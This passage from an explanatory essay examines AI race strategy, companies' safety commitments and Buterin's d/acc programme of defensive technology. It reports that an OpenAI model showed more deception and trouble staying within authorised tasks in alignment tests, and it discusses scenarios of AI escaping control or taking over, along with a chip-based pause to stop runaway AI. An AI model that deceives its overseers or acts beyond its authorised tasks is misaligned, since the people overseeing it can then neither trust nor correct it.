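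This plan is more cautious than racing to win, but it works only if companies in democratic countries use the buffer for safety. A three-year lead over China would not make anyone safer if American companies used it to race one another. Amodei therefore wants the same legal rules for all of them, and he admits he has had little success in getting such rules.

Amodei also doubts that anyone could persuade China to stop, because he sees no way to enforce an agreement. Yet he calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. If chips are scarce enough for export controls to hold a country back for years, inspectors could also count them to check whether both sides were slowing down as agreed. Amodei could answer that either government might hide some chips or break the agreement once it was ahead. Those risks would make an agreement difficult, but that is a weaker objection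 than saying it can't be enforced.

China's leaders have their own reasons for caution. Amodei thinks cooperation against biological weapons has some chance, since even dictatorships do not want mass terrorism. China's leaders presumably do not want to lose control of their own AI either, because a superintelligence that escaped would threaten China as much as the United States. But a rival's plan to use AI for "robust military superiority", as Amodei put it in 2024, gives them a reason to hurry. He can fairly say that China was already trying to catch up, but a strategy of keeping China behind makes it harder to persuade its leaders to slow down.

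### Do the conditions bind?

Developers have tried to turn their conditions into rules by writing safety frameworks. A company sets a threshold for a dangerous capability, tests its models against it, and states in advance which safeguards it must have once a model reaches it. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The required safeguards include classifiers that are hard to trick and protection against theft of the model.

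In 2025 Anthropic's tests suggested that its models might double or triple a person's chance of success in several relevant areas. The company then released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards and accepted the extra cost. This is how a framework should work when the safeguards are ready in time.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, drops that general promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It gives one of the reasons developers give for going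 ahead, which is that if the careful companies paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also says that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the promise before competition had tested it.

Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

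| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay as needed until it does |
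| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's promises to delay do not cover a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards, which is also when a company would be most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic would still have to publish its reasons for going ahead. If those reasons relied heavily on the risk that rivals' systems would pose even if Anthropic held back, its board and a separate oversight trust would have to approve. Anthropic also promises to keep its existing protections against biological weapons whatever others do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version found, still contains an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

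Anthropic had loosened its policy before. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. That May, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, it decided that its stronger security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders. It said that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not add much to the risk. That may be true, but a company is less bound by its commitments if it can revise them shortly before a release.

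The person who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to change course if other developers made no similar commitments. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter on the LessWrong version replies that Anthropic's staff had never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did, and calls the change massive. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that the company is basically giving up on hard commitments, but he would rather it did so openly than silently broke a promise later.

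The new policy is at least consistent with the argument for building first. Anyone who believes that a pause by careful companies would only help careless ones should not promise to pause alone. A promise to stop if rivals do can even be more useful, because it offers them something in return for their own restraint. But it fails if every company waits for strong evidence about all the others. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under these policies, one company's carelessness can give others a reason to relax their own precautions.

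However, safety concerns sometimes outweigh competition. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Giving up a planned release during a commercial race is good evidence that OpenAI's standards can affect its decisions.

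The sacrifice turned out to be fairly small, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and that model later cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. It is harder to know what the company would do if a fault took two years to fix and a rival was about to overtake it. A developer that shelves a release can also still use the model internally and train the next one. Suleyman's pledge would go further, because he promised to stop development itself, but he has not named a test that would trigger a stop.

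### Is an obedient AI enough?

Nielsen thinks that even if every developer kept its promises and solved alignment, the power a superintelligence would give its users could still put people in great danger. He complains that some people persuade themselves that AI will not go rogue and conclude that all will be well. Some of them also hope that devices connecting brains to computers will help humanity keep up with AI. Such devices might help against a rogue system but also give malicious people new ways to do harm.

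This objection is most damaging to Altman's plan, whose second step is to give superintelligence to as many people as possible. He trusts society to adapt quickly and wants it to set broad limits on what users may do. Amodei's view is closer to Nielsen's. He points out that people with the skill to release a plague seldom want to, because they tend to have careers and a lot to lose. An AI that guided anyone through the work would remove that protection, even if it did exactly what its user asked.

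Amodei's answer is to train models to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic forbids Claude to help with biological weapons no matter who asks, so a model that is aligned in his sense will sometimes disobey its users. This deals with part of the problem if other developers do the same and nobody steals or alters a model. It helps less with discoveries that are dangerous in themselves. Amodei describes "mirror life", organisms built from molecules that are mirror images of the natural ones. Nothing on Earth might be able to digest them, and in the worst case they could spread and destroy all other life. A well-meaning scientist using an aligned AI might find an easy way to make them while looking for longer-lasting medicines, and other people could then use the method without any AI.

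Nielsen's coceleration would therefore have to reach well beyond the AI models themselves. Companies will pay to make a model follow instructions, because customers want that. They have much less reason to pay for protection against what a stranger might do with published knowledge, so governments and other institutions have to supply it. As an example of how much is missing, Amodei points out that American federal law does not require companies that make DNA to order to check whether an order contains a dangerous pathogen. In a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that included the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

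## How does selective acceleration work?

Supporters of selective acceleration hope to change which technologies arrive first, so that people need not choose between speeding everything up and holding everything back. They want many more protections in place early. For example, governments could require checks on DNA orders before anyone uses AI to design a plague.

### Changing the order of arrival

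Bostrom proposed selective acceleration in his 2002 paper on existential risks, under the name "differential technological development". He doubted that governments could permanently ban a technology with large commercial value, especially one that people could build without rare materials or big factories. With some technologies, a single breach of the ban could be fatal. But governments, funders and scientists can affect how fast each technology develops, and therefore the order in which they arrive. Bostrom advised them to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, above all those that protect people from other technologies. In biology, for example, vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors should come before easy ways to engineer a pathogen.

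Someone can accept most of what the founders of Mechanize say about inevitability and still follow the advice to accelerate selectively, because even delaying a technology can change the order in which technologies arrive.

Suppose that a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in twenty, and that each unprotected year carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe during the ten-year gap is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If people bring the defence forward by five years and delay the danger by three, the gap shrinks to two years and the chance to about 4%. If all technology instead developed twice as fast, the danger would arrive in five years and the defence in ten, and the chance would fall to about 10%. But bringing the defence forward by five years would reduce the chance just as much without hastening the danger.

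The safest order in which to develop technologies can be hard to determine. In a 2003 essay on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom argued that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology but not the reverse. The principle alone therefore doesn't settle whether to slow AI down, and someone who expects AI to be mainly protective can use the same principle to argue for speeding it up.

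Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors developed the idea further in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). Most attempts at responsible innovation try to improve one technology at a time, whereas Sandbrink and his co-authors look at how technologies affect one another. They distinguish risk-increasing technologies from three kinds that reduce risk. A safety technology changes the risky technology itself, a defensive technology limits the harm without changing it, and a substitute offers similar benefits at lower risk. These categories apply to very different fields.

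| Kind of technology | Energy | Biology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Coal power | Methods that make viruses more contagious | Agents that can hack without human help |
| Safety | Equipment that captures carbon at the power station | DNA-making machines that reject dangerous sequences | Training that keeps agents within their instructions |
| Defensive | Sea walls | Vaccines | Programs that find and repair flaws in software |
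| Substitute | Solar power | Harmless viruses that stand in for dangerous ones in experiments | Systems that work in one field only, such as medicine |

A government can delay a risk-increasing technology, advance a risk-reducing one, or do both. Safety technologies need the most care, because they can make the risky technology more attractive. Training from human feedback, for example, helped make ChatGPT a product that millions of people wanted. Substitutes tend to have the opposite effect, since a country with cheap solar power has less reason to burn coal.

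### Why Buterin makes an exception for AI

The best-known programme of selective acceleration is d/acc, which Buterin set out in *My techno-optimism* (2023) a month after Andreessen published his manifesto. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential.

Buterin is uneasy about slowing any technology. He thinks that even a decade of delay does great harm, and that slowing one sector is risky because others depend on it. He sympathises with e/acc in many areas, and considers American drug regulators far too willing to delay treatments. But he disagrees with Andreessen about what produced technology's good record. In his view, the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about climate change led engineers to work on them and companies and governments to fund the research. He concludes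 that people have to choose the directions they want, because the pursuit of profit won't automatically lead to them.

Buterin worries about AI because it is a new type of mind that may overtake ours. He groups it with the origin of life and the rise of humans above other animals, rather than with the telephone or the printing press, as many people do when they dismiss the danger. He agrees that pessimists about those earlier technologies were wrong on balance. He also thinks that enough of civilisation would survive a nuclear war or an artificial pandemic for people to rebuild, but that a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, even on Mars.

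Buterin also isn't sure that he would want to live with a friendly superintelligence. When he asked people to name a depiction of a future with superintelligence that they would like to live in, they most often chose Iain Banks's Culture novels. The humans in these novels live in comfort for about 400 years, alongside vastly more intelligent machines called Minds. But the Minds seem to be completely in charge, and Buterin thinks the humans are little more than pets. He doubts that people could stay in charge just by giving the orders. He asks the reader to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old child, and guesses that most adults could talk the child into signing a paper that set them free.

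Like Amodei, Buterin fears that AI could free dictators from relying on people who might disobey them. In 2023 OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he feared that a political elite of that size could use similar methods to control a whole country.

Buterin therefore distrusts many plans for making AI safe. He writes that they give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope that the group will use it wisely. In polls on three online platforms, he asked people whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years. They voted overwhelmingly for delay, whichever of three possible monopolists he named. People who answer his polls are probably more suspicious of central power than most, but the result suggests that even some keen supporters of technology would accept such a delay to avoid a monopoly.

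### Does easy defence make people freer?

Buterin argues that places that are easy to defend can sustain freer governments. His main example is Switzerland. Mountains helped protect it, and it leaves much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He also cites the highlands of Zomia in Southeast Asia, where the anthropologist James C. Scott described people who lived for centuries largely outside the control of states. The open Eurasian steppe had no such barriers, and Buterin calls it the exact opposite of a political utopia. Where attack is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest side rules, or to give permanent power to someone who promises to protect them.

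Defensive technology could make it easier to keep people safe without restricting their freedom. If scientists can make vaccines quickly, governments have less reason to punish people who spread a disease. If computers are secure, the police have less reason to invade everyone's privacy in search of hackers.

Buterin prefers this to punishment partly because he thinks large groups are bad at agreeing on whom to punish. He learned this while advising Gitcoin Grants, which lets the public help decide how to divide money among open-source projects. After some Twitter influencers received large sums, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, but many participants hated the idea.

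The evidence from geography is suggestive but thin, because Buterin gives only a few cases and there are counterexamples. North Korea is mountainous and hard to invade, yet its people are among the least free in the world. A medieval castle protected a lord from his peasants as well as from his rivals. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, concedes the point about castles and says he wants the kind of defence that democratic Switzerland has. Freedom therefore depends on who controls the defence. To a dictator, a system that tracks every citizen is also defensive, so d/acc has to make decentralisation a separate aim.

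### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides threats into physical and digital. Physical threats are either large, such as bombs, or microscopic, such as viruses. He divides digital threats by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. They can usually agree when someone breaks into a bank account, but often can't when someone spreads a disputed claim.

| Threat | Defence | How it helps |
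|---|---|---|
| Large physical threats | Local supplies and satellite internet | People can survive when long supply chains fail |
| Disease | Air filters, cheap tests and open-source vaccines | Fewer people catch a new virus before a vaccine arrives |
| Cyberattack | Secure chips and zero-knowledge proofs | People can prove what they need to without exposing private data |
| Misinformation | Community Notes and prediction markets | Readers get corrections and odds without a central censor |

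Buterin considers resilient infrastructure more underrated than missile shields as a defense against large physical threats. He writes that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, and that the Starlink satellite network did much to keep Ukraine connected after Russia invaded. Equipment that lets a town live without distant suppliers is also hard to use in an attack.

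His most detailed example is about disease. He imagines a virus that appears in 2042, when buildings filter their air and people carry pocket testers that can detect it within days of its discovery. People do little in response. About 60% wear a mask if their tester finds the virus and stay at home if infected, and the outbreak disappears in two months.

Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others, and air filters cut this to two. If 60% of people then follow a routine that stops them from passing the virus on, the average falls to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the outbreak dies out because each case leads to less than one more. Without the filters, the same routine would leave the average at 1.6, and the outbreak would keep growing. The filters also work without anyone having to identify the virus or obey an order, so Buterin hopes they could replace much of the compulsion that governments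 used against Covid-19.

In cyber defence, his favourite tool is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Someone with a digitally signed passport could prove to a website that they are a citizen of a certain country and have not already registered, without revealing which citizen they are. The site could then keep out fake accounts without collecting names.

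He admires Community Notes as a defence against misinformation. It lets users of X (formerly Twitter) add corrections to one another's posts, and it favours notes that win approval across the political spectrum. A note that a thousand people on one side like and everyone on the other side rejects may never appear, while one with modest support from both sides can. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, give readers a rough probability while the facts are still in dispute.

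In 2025 Buterin added that many protective tools also improve ordinary life. Solar panels and batteries keep a house running after a disaster and provide clean power the rest of the time. This helps the programme because people will pay for such tools long before they need the protection.

Buterin accepts that the line between attack and defence is blurred. Nuclear weapons favour attackers, for example, but he considers nuclear power neutral. He argues that the distinction is still useful, just as "freedom" is a useful idea even though people disagree about whether high taxes reduce it. This is a good answer when a funder is choosing between air filters and more contagious viruses. It is less useful for a general-purpose AI model, which can find a flaw in a program for someone who wants to repair it or someone who wants to exploit it.

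### What goes wrong if one part is missing?

Buterin explains why he wants defence, decentralisation and acceleration together by considering what would happen without each one. A movement that pursued decentralisation and acceleration without defence would be a more egalitarian e/acc. It might prevent one group from ruling everyone, but if the new technologies made attack easy, people would face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a self-appointed protector who never gave up power. It would also have no good response if AI systems as a group displaced humans.

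Other people want defence and speed but are happy to put a central authority in charge. As an extreme case, Buterin quotes Bostrom's scenario in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that sends video and sound for machines to check. Buterin objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He notes that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, though this is unproven, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. But a central authority can also stop dangers that scattered groups would miss, so his examples justify checks on it more clearly than they justify doing without it.

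People who want decentralised defence but reject acceleration would give up the benefits of growth. Buterin also thinks their position is unstable, because whoever secretly breaks the rules and keeps inventing will get ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for a time, citing the limited spread of nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think it can work for ever. The emergency pause he proposes would face the same pressure to cheat, which is one reason he keeps it short.

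### What if superintelligence comes too soon?

Buterin found the reply to his 2023 essay from people who work on AI safety the most compelling. They said that people could build all these defences if they had half a century to prepare. But if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, they argued, accelerating the good technologies isn't enough, and governments also have to slow the bad ones. Buterin admitted that his first essay had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. In 2025 he proposed two policies in case the risk is high and perhaps five years remain.

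He wanted rules that would not go out of date quickly. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also thinks armies are most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, and governments usually exempt their own armies from safety rules.

The milder policy is legal liability, so that people who cause serious harm with AI have to pay for it. Buterin considers who should pay:

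- **Users** decide what an AI system does. If they are liable, they will want tools that respond to their wishes, which he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", and will avoid systems that act independently.
- **Deployers**, the companies that offer AI as a service, usually have more money than users and can refuse dangerous customers.
- **Developers** influence how safe a model is before anyone uses it. Buterin thinks they should owe more to the public if they keep more control over their models.
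- **Owners of hijacked equipment** would be liable if an AI system took over their computers or laboratories and used them to do catastrophic harm.

An individual user may be too poor to pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company is not, so the company would still want to sell products that don't get its customers sued. That works for moderate harms, but the judgment-proof problem remains for extinction, because no customer could pay the damages.

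Making equipment owners liable partly avoids this problem. Long before any attempt at takeover, ordinary criminals will use AI to hijack computers and do serious damage. If owners have to pay for that damage, they will secure their machines, leaving fewer for a superintelligence to seize later. But the rule could ruin a victim such as a small hospital, even if no affordable precaution would have stopped the attack. A law could spare owners who had taken reasonable care, but then someone would have to define reasonable care and keep the definition up to date, which is the problem that liability was meant to avoid.

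If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the world to be able to make a "soft pause". It would cut the available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. In its more advanced form, it would work like this:

1. Manufacturers build a secure chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into laptops or phones.
2. Each week, the hardware keeps running only if it receives signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.
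3. The same signatures serve every device, so the bodies cannot keep one machine running without keeping all of them running.
4. If an advanced AI system starts to behave dangerously, the bodies withhold their signatures and the machines stop.

If the world's AI computing power had been tripling every year, a 90% cut would return it to its level of about two years earlier, and a 99% cut to its level of about four years earlier. Developers would keep their better software, so progress would slow a great deal but not stop. Buterin thinks that having 10 or 100 times less computing power could also decide whether a runaway AI won a fast struggle against the people trying to stop it. If AI would end all death and we count only people now alive, a two-year pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points to break even. Buterin thinks people could get a lot done in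 that time, because one year of wartime effort can achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency.

Buterin proposes three bodies that could each switch off most of the world's AI, which seems strange for a decentraliser because they would hold an enormous amount of central power. He answers that they could stop only everyone or no one, so they could not use the switch to favour their friends. He contrasts this with a plan by Aschenbrenner, in which the United States would race to a decisive lead and then more or less force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks that if people have to be limited, the limits should be the same for everyone.

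But equal limits would also make the plan hard to adopt. An army that relied on AI would have to let foreign officials turn its machines off, so a government might refuse to buy the hardware or might make its own without the chip. Chips made before the scheme began would not have the lock either. Buterin admits that both policies have holes and can only provide extra time, since he expects a task that needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop about five years later. In the meantime, he wants people to build defences against the ways an AI might take over. d/acc includes work to stop an AI from breaking into computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it and distrust one another.

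In the longer run, he hopes that people will become part of superintelligence rather than face it as a separate species. He wants developers to build AI as tools for now, then connect people to it more closely through virtual reality and devices that read signals from nerves and brains. Nielsen's warning that such devices could also help malicious people applies here too.

### Where Buterin and Verdon agree

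In March 2026 Buterin debated Verdon, the founder of e/acc, in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast from the investment firm that Andreessen co-founded. Buterin wants some technologies, such as vaccines and secure software, to advance as fast as anyone in e/acc would want, and his caution is mostly about AI. The publisher's description gives e/acc's message as "go faster" and d/acc's as "accelerate, but carefully", which wrongly makes d/acc sound like a slower version of e/acc.

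Buterin and Verdon both favour open-source technology and fear that a few companies or governments will control AI, but they disagree about the remedy. According to MEXC's *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?*, Buterin argued for decentralised defensive infrastructure, while Verdon answered that broad technological acceleration is the best way to counter monopoly.

Verdon's remedy works if newcomers can keep catching up with the leaders, as they often have in computing. It fails if the leaders can use their own AI to improve the next version faster than anyone else, because speed then widens their lead. Openness spreads power more reliably than speed does, because a technology that anyone may copy will spread widely even if it develops slowly, whereas a few firms can keep a fast-moving one to themselves.

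They disagree most clearly over whether to slow AI down. According to Coinlive, Buterin said in the debate that he does not oppose AGI but thinks it would be safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four. He considered a four-year delay worthwhile but a 400-year delay unacceptable. The same break-even calculation gives similar answers. A four-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about three percentage points, but after 400 years everyone now alive would be dead, so no reduction in risk could justify the wait.

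Buterin therefore opposes freezing technology for ever as much as Verdon does, so e/acc's warnings against a static civilisation do not apply to him. However, he doubts whether humanity can choose the eight-year path. If it cannot, the defences will have to be ready in four years, which strengthens the case for funding them now.

### Should the careful companies win the race?

Later in 2026, Buterin addressed people who share his fear of AI but want the most careful companies to win. The blogger Scott Alexander had criticised a strategy called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Under SURA, employees who think their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world would resign and publicly explain why. Alexander wanted to leave room for what he calls Plan C, in which companies that care about alignment race as far ahead as possible, then pause just before AI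 becomes extremely dangerous. They work on safety during the pause and release their system at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up.

Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, says that Plan C is basically the same as the cruder calls for America to dominate AI. Both rest on the assumption that we are the good guys and should therefore build the dangerous technology first. He criticises the plan using Alexander's own earlier distinction between "symmetric" weapons such as violence, which work as well for bad people as for good ones, and "asymmetric" weapons such as honest debate, which favour whoever is right. Racing for a lead is symmetric, since any company that thinks well of itself can do it. Buterin intends d/acc to be asymmetric, and wrote in 2025 that it should protect people without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

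EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports Buterin's further point that if several careful companies adopted the plan, each might come to see the others' speed as a threat. Anthropic and OpenAI have already faced this difficulty.

Alexander's position is more moderate than the name "Plan C" may suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, strongly disagrees with him but notes that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause. Alexander objects to people who campaign mainly or only for SURA. A defender of Plan C can say that resignations don't make anybody safer if less careful colleagues take over the work, and that d/acc's defences may not be ready in time. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in his own view, and thinks anyone more confident about where AI is going is "totally crazy".

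As an alternative, Buterin wants to spread defensive AI tools widely enough that no organisation has a decisive advantage. He also suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would divide a model's weights among several countries so that no one organisation held them all. He sympathises with companies in China and elsewhere that publish their models' weights for anyone to use. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight to these proposals.

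Some of these proposals conflict. The sandbox prevents any one group from having a complete model, while open weights give one to everyone, including people who want to remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall the weights once a company has published them. Open weights therefore support decentralisation but may weaken defence, and d/acc has no rule for choosing between the two. The soft pause would still help somewhat, because running a powerful published model on a large scale takes a lot of hardware.

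### Who pays for defence?

Buterin insists that projects he supports be open source where possible, because people trust a vaccine or a security tool more if they can inspect it. But a company that gives its designs away finds it harder to profit, so d/acc needs other funding.

One method he has helped develop is quadratic funding, which rewards projects that many people support. If donors give a project the amounts *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project should receive

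(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²,

with a central fund adding whatever the donors have not paid. A hundred people who give $1 each earn a project $10,000, whereas one person who gives $100 earns it only $100. In practice the fund has a limited budget and scales these sums down. The formula also invites fraud, because the rich donor could split the $100 among a hundred fake accounts and collect the $10,000. Zero-knowledge proofs could prevent this by showing that each donor is a different person.

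Popular projects still tend to win, while widely used but little-noticed software gets little money. Buterin's newer method, deep funding, therefore asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third and by how much. He argues that people are bad at judging total value, citing a study in which they offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 or 200,000. Competing AI models then estimate the comparisons that the jurors did not make, and the organisers give most weight to the models that best match the jurors' answers.

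Most of the money so far has come through more ordinary routes. In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent Buterin a huge amount of it as a publicity stunt, and he gave much of it to CryptoRelief, an Indian Covid charity. In 2022 CryptoRelief returned $100 million to him for faster and riskier research, which he funds through an organisation called Balvi. Balvi has supported air-quality monitors, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, open-source vaccines and a system that searches public data for early signs of epidemics. The podcast 80,000 Hours has advertised a programme for founders of defensive technology companies at Entrepreneur First, an investor that helps people start businesses. Entrepreneur First pays the founders a stipend for 12 weeks and may then invest $250,000 in each company.

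Larger programmes apply the same principle without using Buterin's name for it. DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $29.5 million in prizes for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software, and had the finalists release their systems as open source. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, which aims to give mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, drew up a five-year, $3.5 billion plan to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

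Together, these come to less than $4 billion over several years. Most of Jones's simulations, by contrast, justified spending 1% of GDP a year on AI safety, which is about $300 billion for the United States alone.

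## Can protective technology keep ahead of dangerous technology?

More money for defence will help only if funders can recognise protective technologies in advance, speed them up without also speeding up the dangerous ones, and have them ready in time. Air filters easily meet the first two conditions, but many other technologies do not.

### Telling protection from danger

A dual-use technology is one that people can use for both good and harm. AI that finds software flaws is an example. It is useful to developers, but New Zealand's national cybersecurity agency warns in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that it will also let attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

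Nielsen thinks that most technologies are dual use in some sense, and that it is surprisingly difficult to classify them as offensive or defensive. Many countries describe their nuclear weapons as defensive. Being able to kill people with a technology doesn't by itself make it offensive, since a country could kill people by withholding a vaccine, and a vaccine isn't a weapon. Nielsen finds it easier to ask whose interests a technology serves, though people who spread false claims often sincerely believe they are helping.

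Defenders also need research on attacks. According to *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement* (2023), researchers who turn software flaws into working attacks help developers see which flaws are urgent and whether their protections work. A funder who refused to pay for any such research would therefore weaken defence.

Buterin is wary of weapons even when the cause seems good. In the podcast interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he warns that someone might start building military technology because of the war in Ukraine and a year later be facing a completely different conflict in Gaza. He prefers tools like air filters, which are hard to use against anyone. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't cover most of the technologies people argue about.

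### How investment can favour attackers first

A technology correctly labelled protective or dangerous may need a different label later. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens to the offence-defence balance when attackers and defenders both invest more. Earlier scholars often treated the balance as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars of attack to overcome one dollar of defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio can change as spending rises.

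Half a wall along a country's border is nearly useless because an attacker can go round it, so a defender who can afford the whole wall gets much more than twice the protection that half would give. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through that gap in 1940.

Software has gaps of this kind too. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them, and defenders find and fix *D*. If both sides search at random, the number of flaws that attackers can still use is on average

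*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

The middle column of the table shows the results of this formula for a program with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard. The last column shows how the results change if a fifth of the fixes never reach the computers that need them.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if every fix is installed | Usable by attackers if 80% of fixes are installed |
|---|---|---|
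| 10 | 9 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 |
| 90 | 9 | 25.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a small share of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better tools mostly help the attackers. Once each side finds more than half, defenders increasingly fix the flaws that attackers discover. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling" and expect it wherever a well-defended point is safe and defenders can eventually cover every point.

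Missile defence probably doesn't follow this pattern. Suppose an attacker fires missiles at a ship and the defender fires one interceptor at each. Each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target, and half of the missiles that get through hit the ship. On average, one missile hits if each side fires 10, and 10 hit if each side fires 100. Equal increases in investment by both sides always lead to more hits, unless the defender can fill the whole sky with interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drone swarms might eventually favour defenders, because drones can hover around a target and block the approaches.

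For software, these results give accelerationists a good argument. If the most dangerous period comes when tools are moderately good, moving through it slowly could prolong the danger. But this argument holds only if the number of flaws stays roughly fixed. Programmers keep writing new code, so defenders win in the long run only if they remove flaws faster than new code adds them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that defenders do better when both sides tend to discover the same flaws. That may happen if everyone uses similar AI models, which is a reason to give defenders the newest model first. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which restricted an early version of Claude Mythos to security researchers. The head start helps only if the researchers can find the flaws, and users can install the fixes, before attackers get a comparable model.

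### Does safety research also make AI more capable?

Safety research can make AI more useful as well as safer. Training from human feedback, for example, did both for ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

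Whether safety research that also advances AI capabilities is worth doing depends on how far it brings forward both dangerous AI and reliable control over it. Suppose that dangerous AI will arrive in eight years and a reliable way to control it in ten. A method that brings control forward by three years and the danger by one would make both arrive in year seven. If it brought the danger forward by four years instead, the period without reliable control would grow from two years to three. Researchers can seldom estimate these effects in advance, but the example shows that a contribution to capability isn't by itself a reason to reject safety work.

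People can also easily mistake general progress in AI for progress on safety. Richard Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general capability and with the computing power used to train it. Companies will improve those scores anyway as they build stronger models. Money intended for safety does more good when spent on problems that general progress does not help solve, or makes worse.

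Some safety work, such as a test for dangerous knowledge or a monitor that watches an agent's actions, adds little to what a model can do. It can still speed up AI indirectly, since a company with a good monitor may feel safe releasing a stronger agent. That is acceptable if the monitor reduces the danger by more than the stronger agent increases it.

### Why protection is short of money

Much protection is what economists call a public good, meaning that many people benefit from it and it is hard to exclude those who don't pay. Suppose an air filter costs a shopkeeper $500 a year and saves the shop $200 in sick days. If it is also worth $2 to each of 400 customers, its total value is $1,000, twice its cost. The shopkeeper would still lose $300 by installing it, and no single customer has a reason to pay for it.

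Attackers have a direct incentive because they can keep what they gain, as a thief does. Successful protection is hard to sell because nobody can point to the pandemic that a filter prevented.

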